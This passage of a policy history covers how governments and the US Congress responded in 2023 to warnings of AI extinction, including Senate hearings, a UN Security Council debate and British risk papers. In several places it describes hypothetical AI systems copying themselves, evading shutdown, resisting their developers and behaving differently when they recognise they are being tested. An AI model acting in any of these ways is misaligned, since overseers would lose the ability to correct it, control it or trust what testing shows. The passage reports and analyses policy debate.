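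One of the listed tests, whether a model can copy itself, bears directly on loss of control. OpenAI had already let the Alignment Research Center test GPT-4 for this, so at least one company was promising to continue something it already did. The larger gap is the lack of any rule for what a company must do if a model can do this. A company could find that its model copies itself, publish a report and release the model without breaking any of the eight promises. It could even leave the worst details out of the report, since companies had to describe tests for dangerous abilities only as far as it was "responsible to publicly disclose" them.

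The testing promise was also tied to major public releases, so a company could train a model of any size and use it internally without the full range of tests. The main duty that applied before release was to protect the weights. Doing so protects against thieves and careless employees, but less against a model that tries to escape. The last promise, to develop and deploy frontier systems, committed companies to more of the work that the pause letter's signatories wanted them to stop.

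Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", according to The Independent's *Biden says AI leaders committing to building ‘safe, secure and trustworthy’ tech*. He was right about some of them, since an outsider could check whether a company had published a report or set up a scheme to reward people who find flaws. But the text includes no licence, inspector or penalty, and officials described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre, of the Washington think tank CNAS, also called them valuable but wrote that they "must lead towards future binding regulations" in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

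Eight more companies joined the voluntary AI commitments on 12 September. The White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and said it was preparing an executive order (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

### Guterres and the Security Council

At a press briefing on 12 June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the alarm bells were loudest from the developers themselves, who had described AI as an existential threat "on a par" with nuclear war (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*). "We must take those warnings seriously," he said. Like Sunak, he restated a request for equal priority as a claim that the risks were equal.

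He then turned to present harms. Generative AI "must not distract us" from the damage that digital technology was already doing, he said, and he listed conflict, threats to democracy and harm to public health. He was using the extinction warning to introduce a different problem, disinformation, which was the subject of the briefing. He mentioned plans for an international accord on governing AI, but most of his proposals concerned social media platforms.

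On 18 July Britain, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, convened the Council's first debate on AI. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), is unusually useful because fifteen governments addressed the same subject on the same morning. Guterres spoke first, saying that AI's creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" and that failing to act on them would be a dereliction of duty to present and future generations. He wanted a new UN body modelled on organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and he announced an advisory board that would report on options by the end of the year.

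Two outside experts followed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did not mention extinction, although the head of his company had signed the statement. He talked about misuse and unpredictable systems, comparing AI developers to people who build engines "without understanding the science of combustion". He mainly asked governments to learn how to test AI systems, because there were no agreed testing standards and so companies knew more than the officials dealing with them. He warned that without such tests, governments risked regulatory capture.

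Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was far blunter. He said that, in his personal view, both near-term and long-term AI "carry a risk of causing human extinction". He warned that near-term AI might exploit human weaknesses without any idea of what life and death are. He added that people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect humanity, and that finding one might take decades. No one else in the debate used the word "extinction", and among the member states only Mozambique and Ecuador used "existential".

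| State | On the danger | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI could aid a "reckless quest for weapons of mass destruction" | A summit on AI safety that autumn |
| United States | Disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and human rights abuses | Voluntary guidelines and a declaration on military AI |
| China | Risks "beyond human control" must not occur | Common principles, agreed through the UN, with national rules suited to each country |
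| Russia | The unknowns far outnumber the knowns | Expert discussion, probably for years, and no supranational regulator |
| Mozambique | AI may be advancing too fast to control safely | A treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerges |
| Ecuador | AI's discoveries might "destroy us" | A legally binding international framework |

James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, spoke in general terms of "risks to humanity" but did not mention the existential threats his prime minister had discussed in Downing Street. The American representative cited the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the risk management framework and the meeting of 4 May. Jean-Pierre had already cited the Blueprint in March, so the extinction statement had not changed how the United States answered such warnings before an international audience.

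China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said the most about loss of control. He wanted to stop AI from "running away from us like a wild horse" and to ensure that people could "press the pause button at critical moments". He meant that people should be able to stop AI systems when necessary, and did not call for a halt to training. He also accused "certain developed countries" of obstructing other countries' technological progress. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China the previous October, so Beijing could have seen stricter international rules as another way to hold China back.

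Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, rejected the premise of the debate, calling attempts to link AI in general with threats to peace "somewhat artificial". He read out an AI system's answer to the question as support, although it began with the statement that AI "can pose certain threats to international peace and security". He argued more persuasively that governments should establish the nature and scale of the risks before choosing a response. But he expected this to take years, which might be too long if the danger was real.

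Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, came closest to stating what would change his government's policy. He said governments should negotiate a treaty to monitor and control the use of AI if "credible evidence" showed that it posed an existential risk. He did not say what evidence would be enough, and states would then have to agree on a treaty while the danger was growing. He also claimed that AI models had become "self-programming machines" in a continuous loop of self-improvement, which was untrue of the models of 2023. His worry was defensible, but he described the technology poorly, as Senator Murphy had in his post about chemistry.

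Ecuador's representative explained the alignment problem to the council by asking how people could ensure that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us". He used the word "existential" for a narrower issue, the spread of robots in warfare. Albania's ambassador called people who warned of a danger to civilisation "more alarmist", but added that the speed of AI's development raised serious questions. Brazil's ambassador thought the General Assembly was a better place to discuss those questions, and called for humility because governments were not yet sure what they did not know.

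The meeting ended after a little over two hours without a decision. In October Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which repeated much of what Zhang had told the council. It called for human control of AI, testing based on levels of risk and an equal right for every country to develop AI. It also opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back, and with them any limits that other countries might set for China.

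### The G7 and von der Leyen

The leaders of the Group of Seven rich democracies launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on generative AI, at their summit in Japan in May. This was before the extinction statement, so the statement did not prompt the talks, though it may have influenced the code of conduct that came out of them. The leaders published that code on 30 October, along with a set of principles, for organisations developing advanced AI. Both were voluntary and, like the American commitments, asked developers to consider whether models could copy themselves.

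On 13 September, von der Leyen (2023) quoted the warning more fully than any other leader. In *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, she told the European Parliament that people should not underestimate the "very real threats" from AI, then read out the extinction statement in full, attributing it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". In calling the threats real, she went further than Sunak had at London Tech Week, but she did not say that extinction was likely or which threats she meant.

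She then made proposals on guardrails, governance and innovation, and few of these proposals depended on the warning. For guardrails, she offered the AI Act, which the Commission had first proposed in 2021. For governance, she wanted an international panel to assess AI's risks and benefits, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. This suited a situation in which experts disagreed and politicians could not tell who was right. The UN later created a panel of this kind. For innovation, she announced that the EU would let AI start-ups train their models on its supercomputers.

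The last of these, her plan to give European start-ups more computing power, is odd in a speech that had just quoted a warning of extinction. Yudkowsky had wanted governments to cap computing power, and she was handing out more of it without setting out any safety conditions, although a start-up might use it only for a small, harmless medical model. A leader who thought extinction was a serious possibility could still have defended the plan by arguing that European start-ups were far from building the most advanced models, but she did not make that argument.

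### Why the tone changed

The leaders justified repeating the warning by pointing to the standing of the people who had signed it. Sunak cited "the creators themselves", Guterres used nearly the same words at the Security Council, and von der Leyen began her list of signatories with developers. Sunak and the White House had also both responded to the extinction statement within about a day, which fits this explanation. The pause letter also had eminent signatories, including Bengio and Russell, but Hinton and the heads of the three leading companies had not signed it.

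However, the request had changed along with the signatories, and leaders could endorse the extinction statement without stopping anyone's work on AI. Their reactions don't show how much of the warmer reception was due to the signatories and how much to the lack of any demand. By attributing the warning to AI's creators, leaders could also raise an alarming possibility without having to defend it personally.

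Another possible explanation is that company heads persuaded leaders in private. There is some support for this in Britain, where "existential threats" appeared in a joint official text on the day Sunak met three men who were about to sign the extinction statement. But his ministers had already written about existential risk in March, and the joint text does not identify who raised it in May. The American case suggests that private access is not a full explanation. Altman and Amodei had also met Harris and Biden at the White House, and PBS's *White House holds news briefing as Biden plans to meet with Congress* reported Jean-Pierre's statement that Biden had been "extensively briefed on ChatGPT". But the official account of the meeting did not mention extinction, and Biden's public comments over the next few months were mostly about social media and safe products.

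The evidence that advisers influenced leaders is even weaker. Clifford's remark shows that someone working for Sunak was worried about mass deaths, but it came after Sunak had replied to the extinction statement. Hassabis was both an adviser and a signatory, so any influence he had as an adviser is hard to separate from his influence as a signatory. Politico's reports on donor-funded advisers show that people worried about AI had access to officials. None of this shows what Sunak heard in private or whether it changed his mind.

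Leaders' ambitions for their own countries and institutions explain more of what they proposed. Sunak wanted a global AI regulator in Britain, von der Leyen said that Europe should "lead the way" with its partners, and Guterres called the UN "the ideal place" to set global standards. Sunak had a particular reason to want a role for Britain, which had left the EU and, as Hayward reported, had failed to persuade the White House to set up a joint technology council like the one the US had with Brussels. A danger that no country could manage alone gave Britain a reason to host other governments.

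The United States already had most of the leading companies and needed a new international body less than Britain did. Its officials also said comparatively little about extinction, as one would expect if ambition mattered. Ambition gave Sunak a reason to hold a summit, but he could have held one on fraud or disinformation, where the evidence was better and people had already been harmed. Who signed the statement is a better explanation for why he talked about extinction.

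## How the US Congress questioned the experts

Ian Hogarth had wanted legislators to question the heads of AI companies under oath, with independent experts present to cross-examine them. The US Senate came close to this on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement. Altman testified to a Judiciary subcommittee alongside Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist and well-known critic of current AI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Each senator had seven minutes per round of questions.

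### A question about humanity, an answer about jobs

Blumenthal began by playing a short speech in what seemed to be his own voice. He then revealed that software had cloned the voice and ChatGPT had written the words. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said she and her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long queues at a polling place in Bloomington, and the reply directed voters to a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street. The senators could see from these examples that AI could impersonate people or mislead voters, even without knowing how a language model works, but they had no similar test for the claim that AI might end humanity.

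The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows Blumenthal quoting a sentence Altman had published in 2015, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," Blumenthal told Altman. He said this was his own biggest nightmare and asked what Altman's was.

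Altman's sentence was about human survival, but when the subject turned to jobs, he went along with it. He expected GPT-4 to eliminate some jobs and create better ones, and he urged senators to think of it as "a tool, not a creature". Montgomery talked about retraining workers. Marcus then said he did not think Altman's worst fear was employment, and that "he never told us what his worst fear actually is". Given a chance to respond, Altman said he feared that his industry could "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

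Altman still had not said what might go wrong, how likely it was, or whether he stood by what he had written in 2015. Blumenthal thanked him, and Hawley's turn began. Blumenthal could have found out whether the head of the best-known AI company believed in the danger by asking one more question, such as whether he meant that everyone could die, but only another witness pressed Altman on it.

Near the end, Marcus observed that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk", although he did not think the technology had reached that stage. Altman thought the focus on current risks had been appropriate but wanted time for later ones too. Blumenthal replied that, after talking to Altman privately, he believed greater danger might be closer than many people appreciated. He apparently did not get Altman to say in public all that he had said in private. Marcus added that Altman's sincerity was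 obvious to anyone sitting next to him. That may have reassured senators who suspected a sales pitch, but it did not show that Altman was right.

### Rules for a danger the witnesses had to assume

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it, deliberately or by accident, "to kill all of us". He then asked the witnesses to propose two or three rules in plain English.

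This was a sensible way for a non-expert to get past a dispute he could not settle, and when Montgomery answered in general terms, he pressed her for specific rules. But because he had told the witnesses to assume the danger, none of them had to say whether it was real. He had also described people misusing AI, and a rule that stops a terrorist may do nothing about a system that resists its own developers. The remedies proposed that day, including one from Hawley, would have applied at different times:

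| Proposed by | Remedy | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | An agency that licenses the most capable models, with safety tests and independent audits | During development and before release |
| Marcus | A safety review like the one for new drugs, and an agency that can recall products | Before and after release to the public |
| Montgomery | Strict rules for the riskiest uses, with disclosure and impact assessments | When somebody puts a model to use |
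| Hawley | A right for anyone harmed by AI to sue the company | After the harm |

Only Altman's licensing proposal clearly covered a model that became dangerous before anyone outside the company had used it. One of the tests he suggested was whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licences because of where the technology was heading rather than what models could do in 2023, so his company's products at the time might not have needed one.

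Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked each witness whether AI needed a new agency. Altman and Marcus said yes. Montgomery said no, and Graham told her he could not understand how anyone could think that. She gave her reason to the next senator, saying that existing regulators could act on present harms without waiting for a new body. The law firm Pillsbury counted Graham and three Democrats, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, among the senators who supported an agency. Blumenthal warned that the companies' experts would "run circles around" an agency that lacked its own scientists. Hawley preferred lawsuits because he expected the industry to capture an agency.

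In one of the most useful exchanges, Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out that any law would have to define what it regulated, and told Altman to "take a stab at it". Altman said a limit on training compute would be easiest, but that he would rather define dangerous abilities. When pressed for examples, he named manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents, but nobody at the hearing could say how an inspector would measure either ability.

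Hawley also asked whether the signatories of the pause letter were right to want a six-month moratorium "on any further AI development". Marcus, who had signed it, corrected him, saying that the letter covered only systems like GPT-5. He added that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally", and that he would rather hold back the release of new systems than their training. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, though he knew of no danger that would stop him. OpenAI was therefore doing much of what the signatories had asked for the time being, although Altman rejected their reasons.

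### The July hearing

By 25 July, Blumenthal was using the word extinction in its ordinary sense. He told the witnesses at that day's hearing that experts had warned of "potentially even human extinction", according to the transcript, also published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He also described an AI system that resists being turned off. He still listed jobs among his nightmares, but as a separate item. The extinction statement had come out in the meantime, and he had read the witnesses' written testimony, so he had two good opportunities to learn what the warning meant. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) counted this as the Judiciary Committee's fifth hearing on AI that year.

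The witnesses were Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, all of whom had signed the extinction statement. Blumenthal called them one of the most distinguished panels he had seen in Congress. Goldman thought a novice could learn something from watching experts try to rebut one another, but nobody on this panel rejected the danger, so senators had to raise any objections themselves.

By the time he testified, Russell had spent a decade on what he called "the problem of control" (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). He gave the senators social media as an example of a badly chosen goal. Companies had trained algorithms to maximise clicks, and the algorithms learned to do it by manipulating users and polarising societies. With large language models, he said, developers do not even know what the goals are. He wanted a compulsory "kill switch" for any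 system that breaks into other computers or copies itself, and forced recalls of systems that break the rules, which would give companies a strong reason to find out how their systems work.

Blumenthal then wrongly suggested that all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei had given a timeframe of two to three years for biological misuse, and he expected truly autonomous systems to take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio said superhuman AI might be a few years or a couple of decades away. He also estimated that the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely, and no senator asked how he had worked this out.

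Hawley asked more persistently about money and power. He got Amodei to agree that reports that Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic, for a stake of at least 10%, were "broadly correct". He also asked what would happen to the supply of AI chips if China invaded Taiwan, and condemned the pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent material for ChatGPT. His office's summary, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), highlighted these subjects. Hawley said the "true nightmare" was a world in which a few companies controlled AI. He could check that worry against facts such as share ownership and factory locations, and as a former state attorney general he knew how to ask about them.

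Blumenthal told the witnesses he did not think a pause was going to happen, so they had little reason to spend time discussing one. He compared the industry to a gold rush. This was a judgement about politics and commerce, and he did not say whether a pause would be a good idea.

### A forecast with a date

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) described the long-term threat to humanity as "at least potentially real" but too abstract and distant for lawmakers to approach directly. He wanted them to focus on what might happen within two or three years.

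Some steps in making a biological weapon, he explained, require expert knowledge that people cannot find in textbooks or through Google. Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity specialists whether AI systems could supply that knowledge. They found that the systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extending the trend suggested a "substantial risk" that AI would fill in all of them within two to three years, which would let many more people carry out a large-scale attack. In his written testimony he added the condition "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He left this condition out of his opening statement but returned to it at the end, when he told senators to focus on "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024".

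He offered two kinds of support. One was Anthropic's study, which he described only "at a very coarse level of detail", adding that officials who had been briefed more fully found it disquieting. He had good reason to keep the details out of a public hearing, since they might have helped an attacker. But no senator asked safer questions, such as how many steps the researchers had tested, how often the systems were wrong, or how much better people did with AI than with a search engine. Blumenthal did praise the study and ask whether the law should require testers to have similar expertise.

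The other support was the speed of progress. Amodei wrote that the power of an AI system was roughly the product of three things: the number of chips used to train it, their speed, and the effectiveness of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. These figures give:

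- At the low end, 2 × 1.4 × 2, or growth of about 5.7 times a year.
- At the high end, 5 × 2 × 2, or growth of 20 times a year.

Over two to three years, that is an increase of about 32 to 8,000 times. Even an exact figure would not show when a model could complete the missing steps, because the formula describes only what goes into training.

The first good test came three years later. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in the summer of 2025. They attempted laboratory tasks chosen to represent the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but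 not by enough to rule out chance.

If the models of mid-2025 could have supplied everything a novice lacked, far more than one in twenty should have finished. This result is evidence against the early end of Amodei's range, at least for beginners. It is weaker evidence about people with some training, and the trial did not include the stronger models of 2026. The trial could also have missed a moderate benefit from AI, because so few people in either group finished.

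In May 2025, within the period Amodei had named, his company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. This was a precaution based on the company's own tests, and it does not show that the model could do so. Amodei's forecast is also hard to judge because it applied only if safeguards were not added, and companies did add them. He never said how large a "substantial risk" was, so nobody can score the forecast as simply right or wrong. The later evidence would have been much easier to use if a senator had asked him in 2023 for a percentage and for a result that would change his mind.

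### An open outline and closed forums

In September Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law. An independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. People harmed by AI could sue. The senators also called for reports of serious incidents, disclosure of training data, and limits on exports of advanced AI to China and other rivals. Their outline combined Altman's proposal for licences with Hawley's for lawsuits and some of the transparency that Marcus and Montgomery wanted. It did not define "advanced", although Ossoff had raised the problem of definition in May.

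They held another hearing on 12 September, with witnesses from Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and Boston University. The journalist Gabby Miller (2023) noted in *Transcript* that it took place the day before the first of Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums. Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for the subject. He and colleagues from both parties held nine forums by December, closed to the public and the press. Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, and Schumer told reporters that everyone there raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. People could agree on that and still want quite different laws, as Altman, Marcus and Montgomery did. Hawley refused to attend, objecting that senators were taking private advice from the companies they were supposed to regulate.

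The forum of 6 December was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Schumer invited Russell, researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, an investor, and critics who were more concerned about present harms. Malo Bourgon attended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had founded. In his written statement, he warned that AI more capable than people could cause human extinction and argued for international controls. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, wrote that his greatest fear was that exaggerated talk of extinction would help lobbyists win rules that crushed open-source software. Ng later described the discussion as lively. He still worried that regulators would stifle innovation in the name of safety, but was glad that senators and their staff were paying attention.

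This was the confrontation between experts that the July hearing had lacked. But the published statements contain only the participants' prepared positions, and without a transcript nobody outside the room can tell whether Bourgon and Ng had answers to each other's arguments. Anyone could read Altman's evasive answer in the May hearing and Marcus's objection to it. The open format also had drawbacks, since turns were short, senators were conscious of the cameras, and one witness could not describe his best evidence. A private session suits a study like Anthropic's, provided that senators bring their own scientists and publish their conclusions.

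### Why no law followed

On 15 May 2024, almost exactly a year after Altman testified, Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap for AI policy. They recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence. They also encouraged Senate committees to work out when the law should require companies to test models before release. Altman, Marcus and Amodei had all told the Judiciary subcommittee that such tests should be required. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a law requiring licences or safety tests for frontier models.

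Part of the explanation is that senators disagreed about the danger. They worried about elections, songwriters' royalties, children and corporate power, and few asked about extinction. But outside testing could have covered several of these worries, so senators did not have to agree on the worst danger to support it. Blumenthal claimed "bipartisan unanimity" that the federal government had to act, and no senator who spoke in July argued against acting.

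Rivalry with China gave senators a reason to hesitate over anything that might slow American companies. Altman warned that a badly designed agency could slow them, and Amodei wrote that giving up the technology would hand its power to adversaries. But in 2023 the rivalry was a stronger argument against halting AI development than against testing AI systems. Russell, who had visited Chinese AI institutions a month before the July hearing, told the subcommittee that people had slightly overstated the threat and that most Chinese systems were inferior copies. Hawley saw no conflict between restricting trade with China and letting Americans sue AI companies.

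Lobbying is harder to assess because much of it happens in private. Altman publicly asked for licences but later opposed a much smaller safety rule, so the companies' testimony is a poor guide to what their lobbyists wanted. Lobbyists may have helped to stall the Blumenthal–Hawley outline, but it never came close to a vote, when outsiders could most easily have seen who was working against it.

Ordinary gridlock is the best-supported explanation, because Congress also failed to pass laws on problems that nobody considered speculative. It had passed no general privacy law, although companies had asked for one. A bill to protect children online passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Technology companies lobbied against that bill too, so gridlock and lobbying are not fully separate explanations. But the bill stalled even though senators had met the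 parents of children harmed by social media and had studied the problem for years. At the May hearing, Durbin had warned his colleagues that Congress was "not designed for" rapid technological change.

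## Britain's risk papers and the Bletchley summit

Like the American senators, Rishi Sunak could not tell whether Hinton or LeCun was right. He decided to hire people to test AI models inside government, and to delay new laws until they had learned more. In the autumn of 2023 he published his officials' analysis of the risks and invited other governments to a summit at Bletchley Park.

### Hogarth's taskforce

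In June 2023 Sunak made Ian Hogarth chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth, who had warned of God-like AI in April, agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build foundation models. His advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

On 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said the taskforce's £100 million was more than any other country was spending on AI safety. The comparison was a little generous, because the taskforce was also working on public services. Hogarth described his staff by their combined experience in frontier AI research, which he put at 50 years in early September and 150 years at the end of October. These figures show fast growth from almost nothing but give little indication of how many people were available to run tests.

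Britain's testers also needed access to models. In June Sunak had announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to theirs. In an October speech he called this "privileged access", but he did not say which models it covered, how long before release the testers would get them, or whether the testers could fine-tune them. Limits on this kind of access had already weakened the Alignment Research Center's test of GPT-4.

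### How officials described loss of control

The UK government published three papers in the week before the summit. According to the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, one drew on intelligence assessments and covered only the period up to 2025. The other two discussed loss of control at some length, but neither was a statement of government policy.

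The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* described two ways people might lose control of AI systems. In the first, people gradually hand over important decisions because AI systems are cheaper or work better, until so much of the economy depends on them that taking back control would be too disruptive. This could happen without any system resisting human control. In the second, AI systems actively try to increase their own influence. Such a system would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to overcome people's countermeasures. The disposition could come from a goal its developers never intended or from a harmful goal that someone gave it deliberately.

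This was more careful than anything a head of government had said in public that year. It also gave sceptics a new risk to consider, because someone who rejects the idea of a machine resisting its makers might still worry about people gradually becoming dependent on AI.

The officials called loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and gave no probability for it. They wrote that many experts thought it very unlikely, while many others saw it as a "real possibility" that could be permanent and catastrophic. Existing models showed early signs of relevant abilities, such as manipulating people and helping with cyberattacks, but not enough to pose a significant risk, and none could survive and copy itself online. For loss of control to become catastrophic, AI would also have to gain some control over systems such as weapons or finance.

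Only the footnotes showed who was disputing how likely loss of control was. On the worried side, the officials named Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, and cited the extinction statement. For the sceptics in this part of the paper, they cited one magazine article by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, twice. Bender and Hanna mainly argue that present harms deserve the attention, so their article is thin support for a claim about how likely "many experts" think loss of control is. The footnotes made the sceptics seem fewer and less eminent than they were. The officials had at least shown the paper to both camps, since Bengio and the sceptic Arvind Narayanan were on the panel that commented on it.

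The officials admitted that they could not predict which specific abilities a larger model would gain. They wrote that safety testing had "no established standards, scientific grounding or engineering best practices", and that models might be able to do more than tests had revealed. On biological weapons, they noted that studies had not yet checked whether AI helped people more than an ordinary web search did.

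Officials concluded that the risks needed more research "regardless of likelihood". This is hard to dispute, since research costs little compared with the harm in question. But a conclusion that holds at any likelihood could not help a minister choose between, say, a reporting rule and a ban. The introduction also oddly described the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI that would permanently deny people its benefits. Taken literally, this means officials worried more about people refusing to use AI than about losing control of it, though they may have meant only that every other harm would damage trust.

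### "Highly unlikely"

The second paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), came from the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence. Its staff consulted more than 50 experts, including Hinton, Demis Hassabis and the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. The staff wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, but that many experts saw this as "highly unlikely". They defined existential risk as the risk of human extinction or societal collapse.

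At the back of the paper they printed the "probability yardstick" that British intelligence analysts use to give words a fixed meaning:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

By this yardstick, the experts whom the officials presented as the doubters put the chance of extinction or collapse at 10% to 20%, at least twice the median in the 2022 AI Impacts survey. The officials almost certainly did not mean this. In the body of the paper they described the same view as a "very low likelihood", a phrase that is not on the yardstick, and they were reporting the opinions of other people, who may have been using ordinary English. But a minister who read only the summary and looked up its wording on the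 yardstick would have taken 10% to 20% to be the doubters' estimate. The officials had no survey of their own to support the word "many", and they did not say which of their 50 consultees held which view.

The officials were more direct about motives than the discussion paper had been. They wrote that many of the experts who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon had a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally could not see inside the models. Companies needed investors and users to believe that their models were powerful. The officials judged these incentives "highly likely" to influence what industry figures said in public and in private. The people they consulted gave estimates of when AGI might first arrive that ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never.

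The papers also explained why loss of control would be hard to legislate against. The abilities that worried their experts most included acting autonomously, evading shutdown, self-improvement, and telling a test from real use. Experts disagreed about whether such abilities could arise only by design or might emerge by themselves as models grew. A government would find it much harder to ban an ability that a developer did not plan and may not notice than one designed deliberately.

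The Office offered five scenarios for 2030 rather than a forecast. It built them by combining different assumptions about capability, ownership, safety, use and world politics.

| Scenario | The most advanced AI | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source agents that plan and act with little supervision | Accidents and cyberattacks, and terrorists begin trying to make bioweapons |
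| AI disrupts the workforce | Capable but fairly narrow systems, mostly owned by large companies | Unemployment, poverty and a public backlash |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems from many suppliers | Fraud and voice cloning overwhelm the authorities |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A system that its maker calls AGI, with evidence to support the claim | Testers cannot tell whether it is hiding something |
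| AI disappoints | Better text generation, still unreliable | Investors leave, and some misuse continues |

The scenarios have no probabilities. The officials left out new government action and any largely happy outcome because they wanted policymakers to test their plans against difficult conditions. This is a reasonable way to plan when nobody trusts the probability estimates. For example, a rule requiring companies to report large training runs might help in the fourth scenario but would do little in the first, where developers combine smaller systems that need less computing power.

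Only the fourth scenario makes existential risk a central problem, and it is awkward for Sunak's policy. In it, an AI system has passed all the agreed checks, but its testers worry that it recognised the checks and behaved differently while they were watching. A state that relied on testing would have done everything it planned and still not know whether the system was safe.

### Sunak's case for not rushing to regulate

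Sunak spoke at the Royal Society on 26 October. Most leaders that year had quoted the extinction warning and moved on, but he gave an argument that a listener could check:

1. People might lose control of AI completely. This was among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", and some experts thought it would never happen.
2. If it did happen, the consequences would be "incredibly serious".
3. Many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of such risks.
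4. Leaders therefore had a responsibility to take the risks seriously "and to act".
5. Only the developers were testing AI for safety, and they should not be "marking their own homework".
6. Britain believed in innovation, and nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.
7. The government should therefore test models itself and "not … rush to regulate".

Sunak's reasoning from the first two points to the fourth is sound. It follows Huw Price's "big bang, low bar" rule and doesn't depend on agreement about the exact figure. The third point adds less than Sunak suggested. His own officials had just written that commercial incentives probably shaped the industry's claims that AGI was near, and critics had already made the same charge about warnings of extinction. He could have left the developers out of his argument without weakening it much.

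The fifth point is a good reason for the state to run its own tests. Sunak added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. One reason is that the relevant knowledge may be classified, so an AI company cannot easily judge whether its model would help somebody build a weapon.

The argument goes wrong at the sixth point, which treats all laws alike. To write a law that says what a safe model is, Parliament would have needed to know what makes a model safe, and in 2023 nobody did. But a law could have required companies to report large training runs or to hand over new models for testing. Parliament did not need to understand how a model works inside to pass either of these, just as it can give an inspector the right to enter a factory before anyone knows what the inspector will find. The Government Office for Science had listed compulsory reporting and compulsory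 safety assessments among the possible measures. The lack of understanding that Sunak described was a reason to want such a law, since the law would have supplied that understanding.

Sunak could have made a better case for waiting. The leading companies were already promising access, so a law might have added little that autumn, and a hurried bill might have left a poor definition of frontier AI in statute for years. Most of the companies were also American, so Britain could have restricted what they sold in Britain but not what they trained in California. These are reasonable grounds for waiting a year or two, but they depend on the companies keeping their promises. Sunak did not say what he would do if a company refused access, or what test result would persuade him to legislate.

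Sunak also offered reassurances that did not fit well with his account of the risk. He told people that this was not a risk they needed "to be losing sleep over right now" and repeatedly promised "peace of mind that we will keep you safe", although he had just explained that even the developers did not fully understand what their models might become capable of. He could honestly have promised only to look for the danger. He then turned to the benefits of AI, citing another £100 million for using it against previously incurable diseases and almost £1 billion for a supercomputer.

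### What the Institute could and could not do

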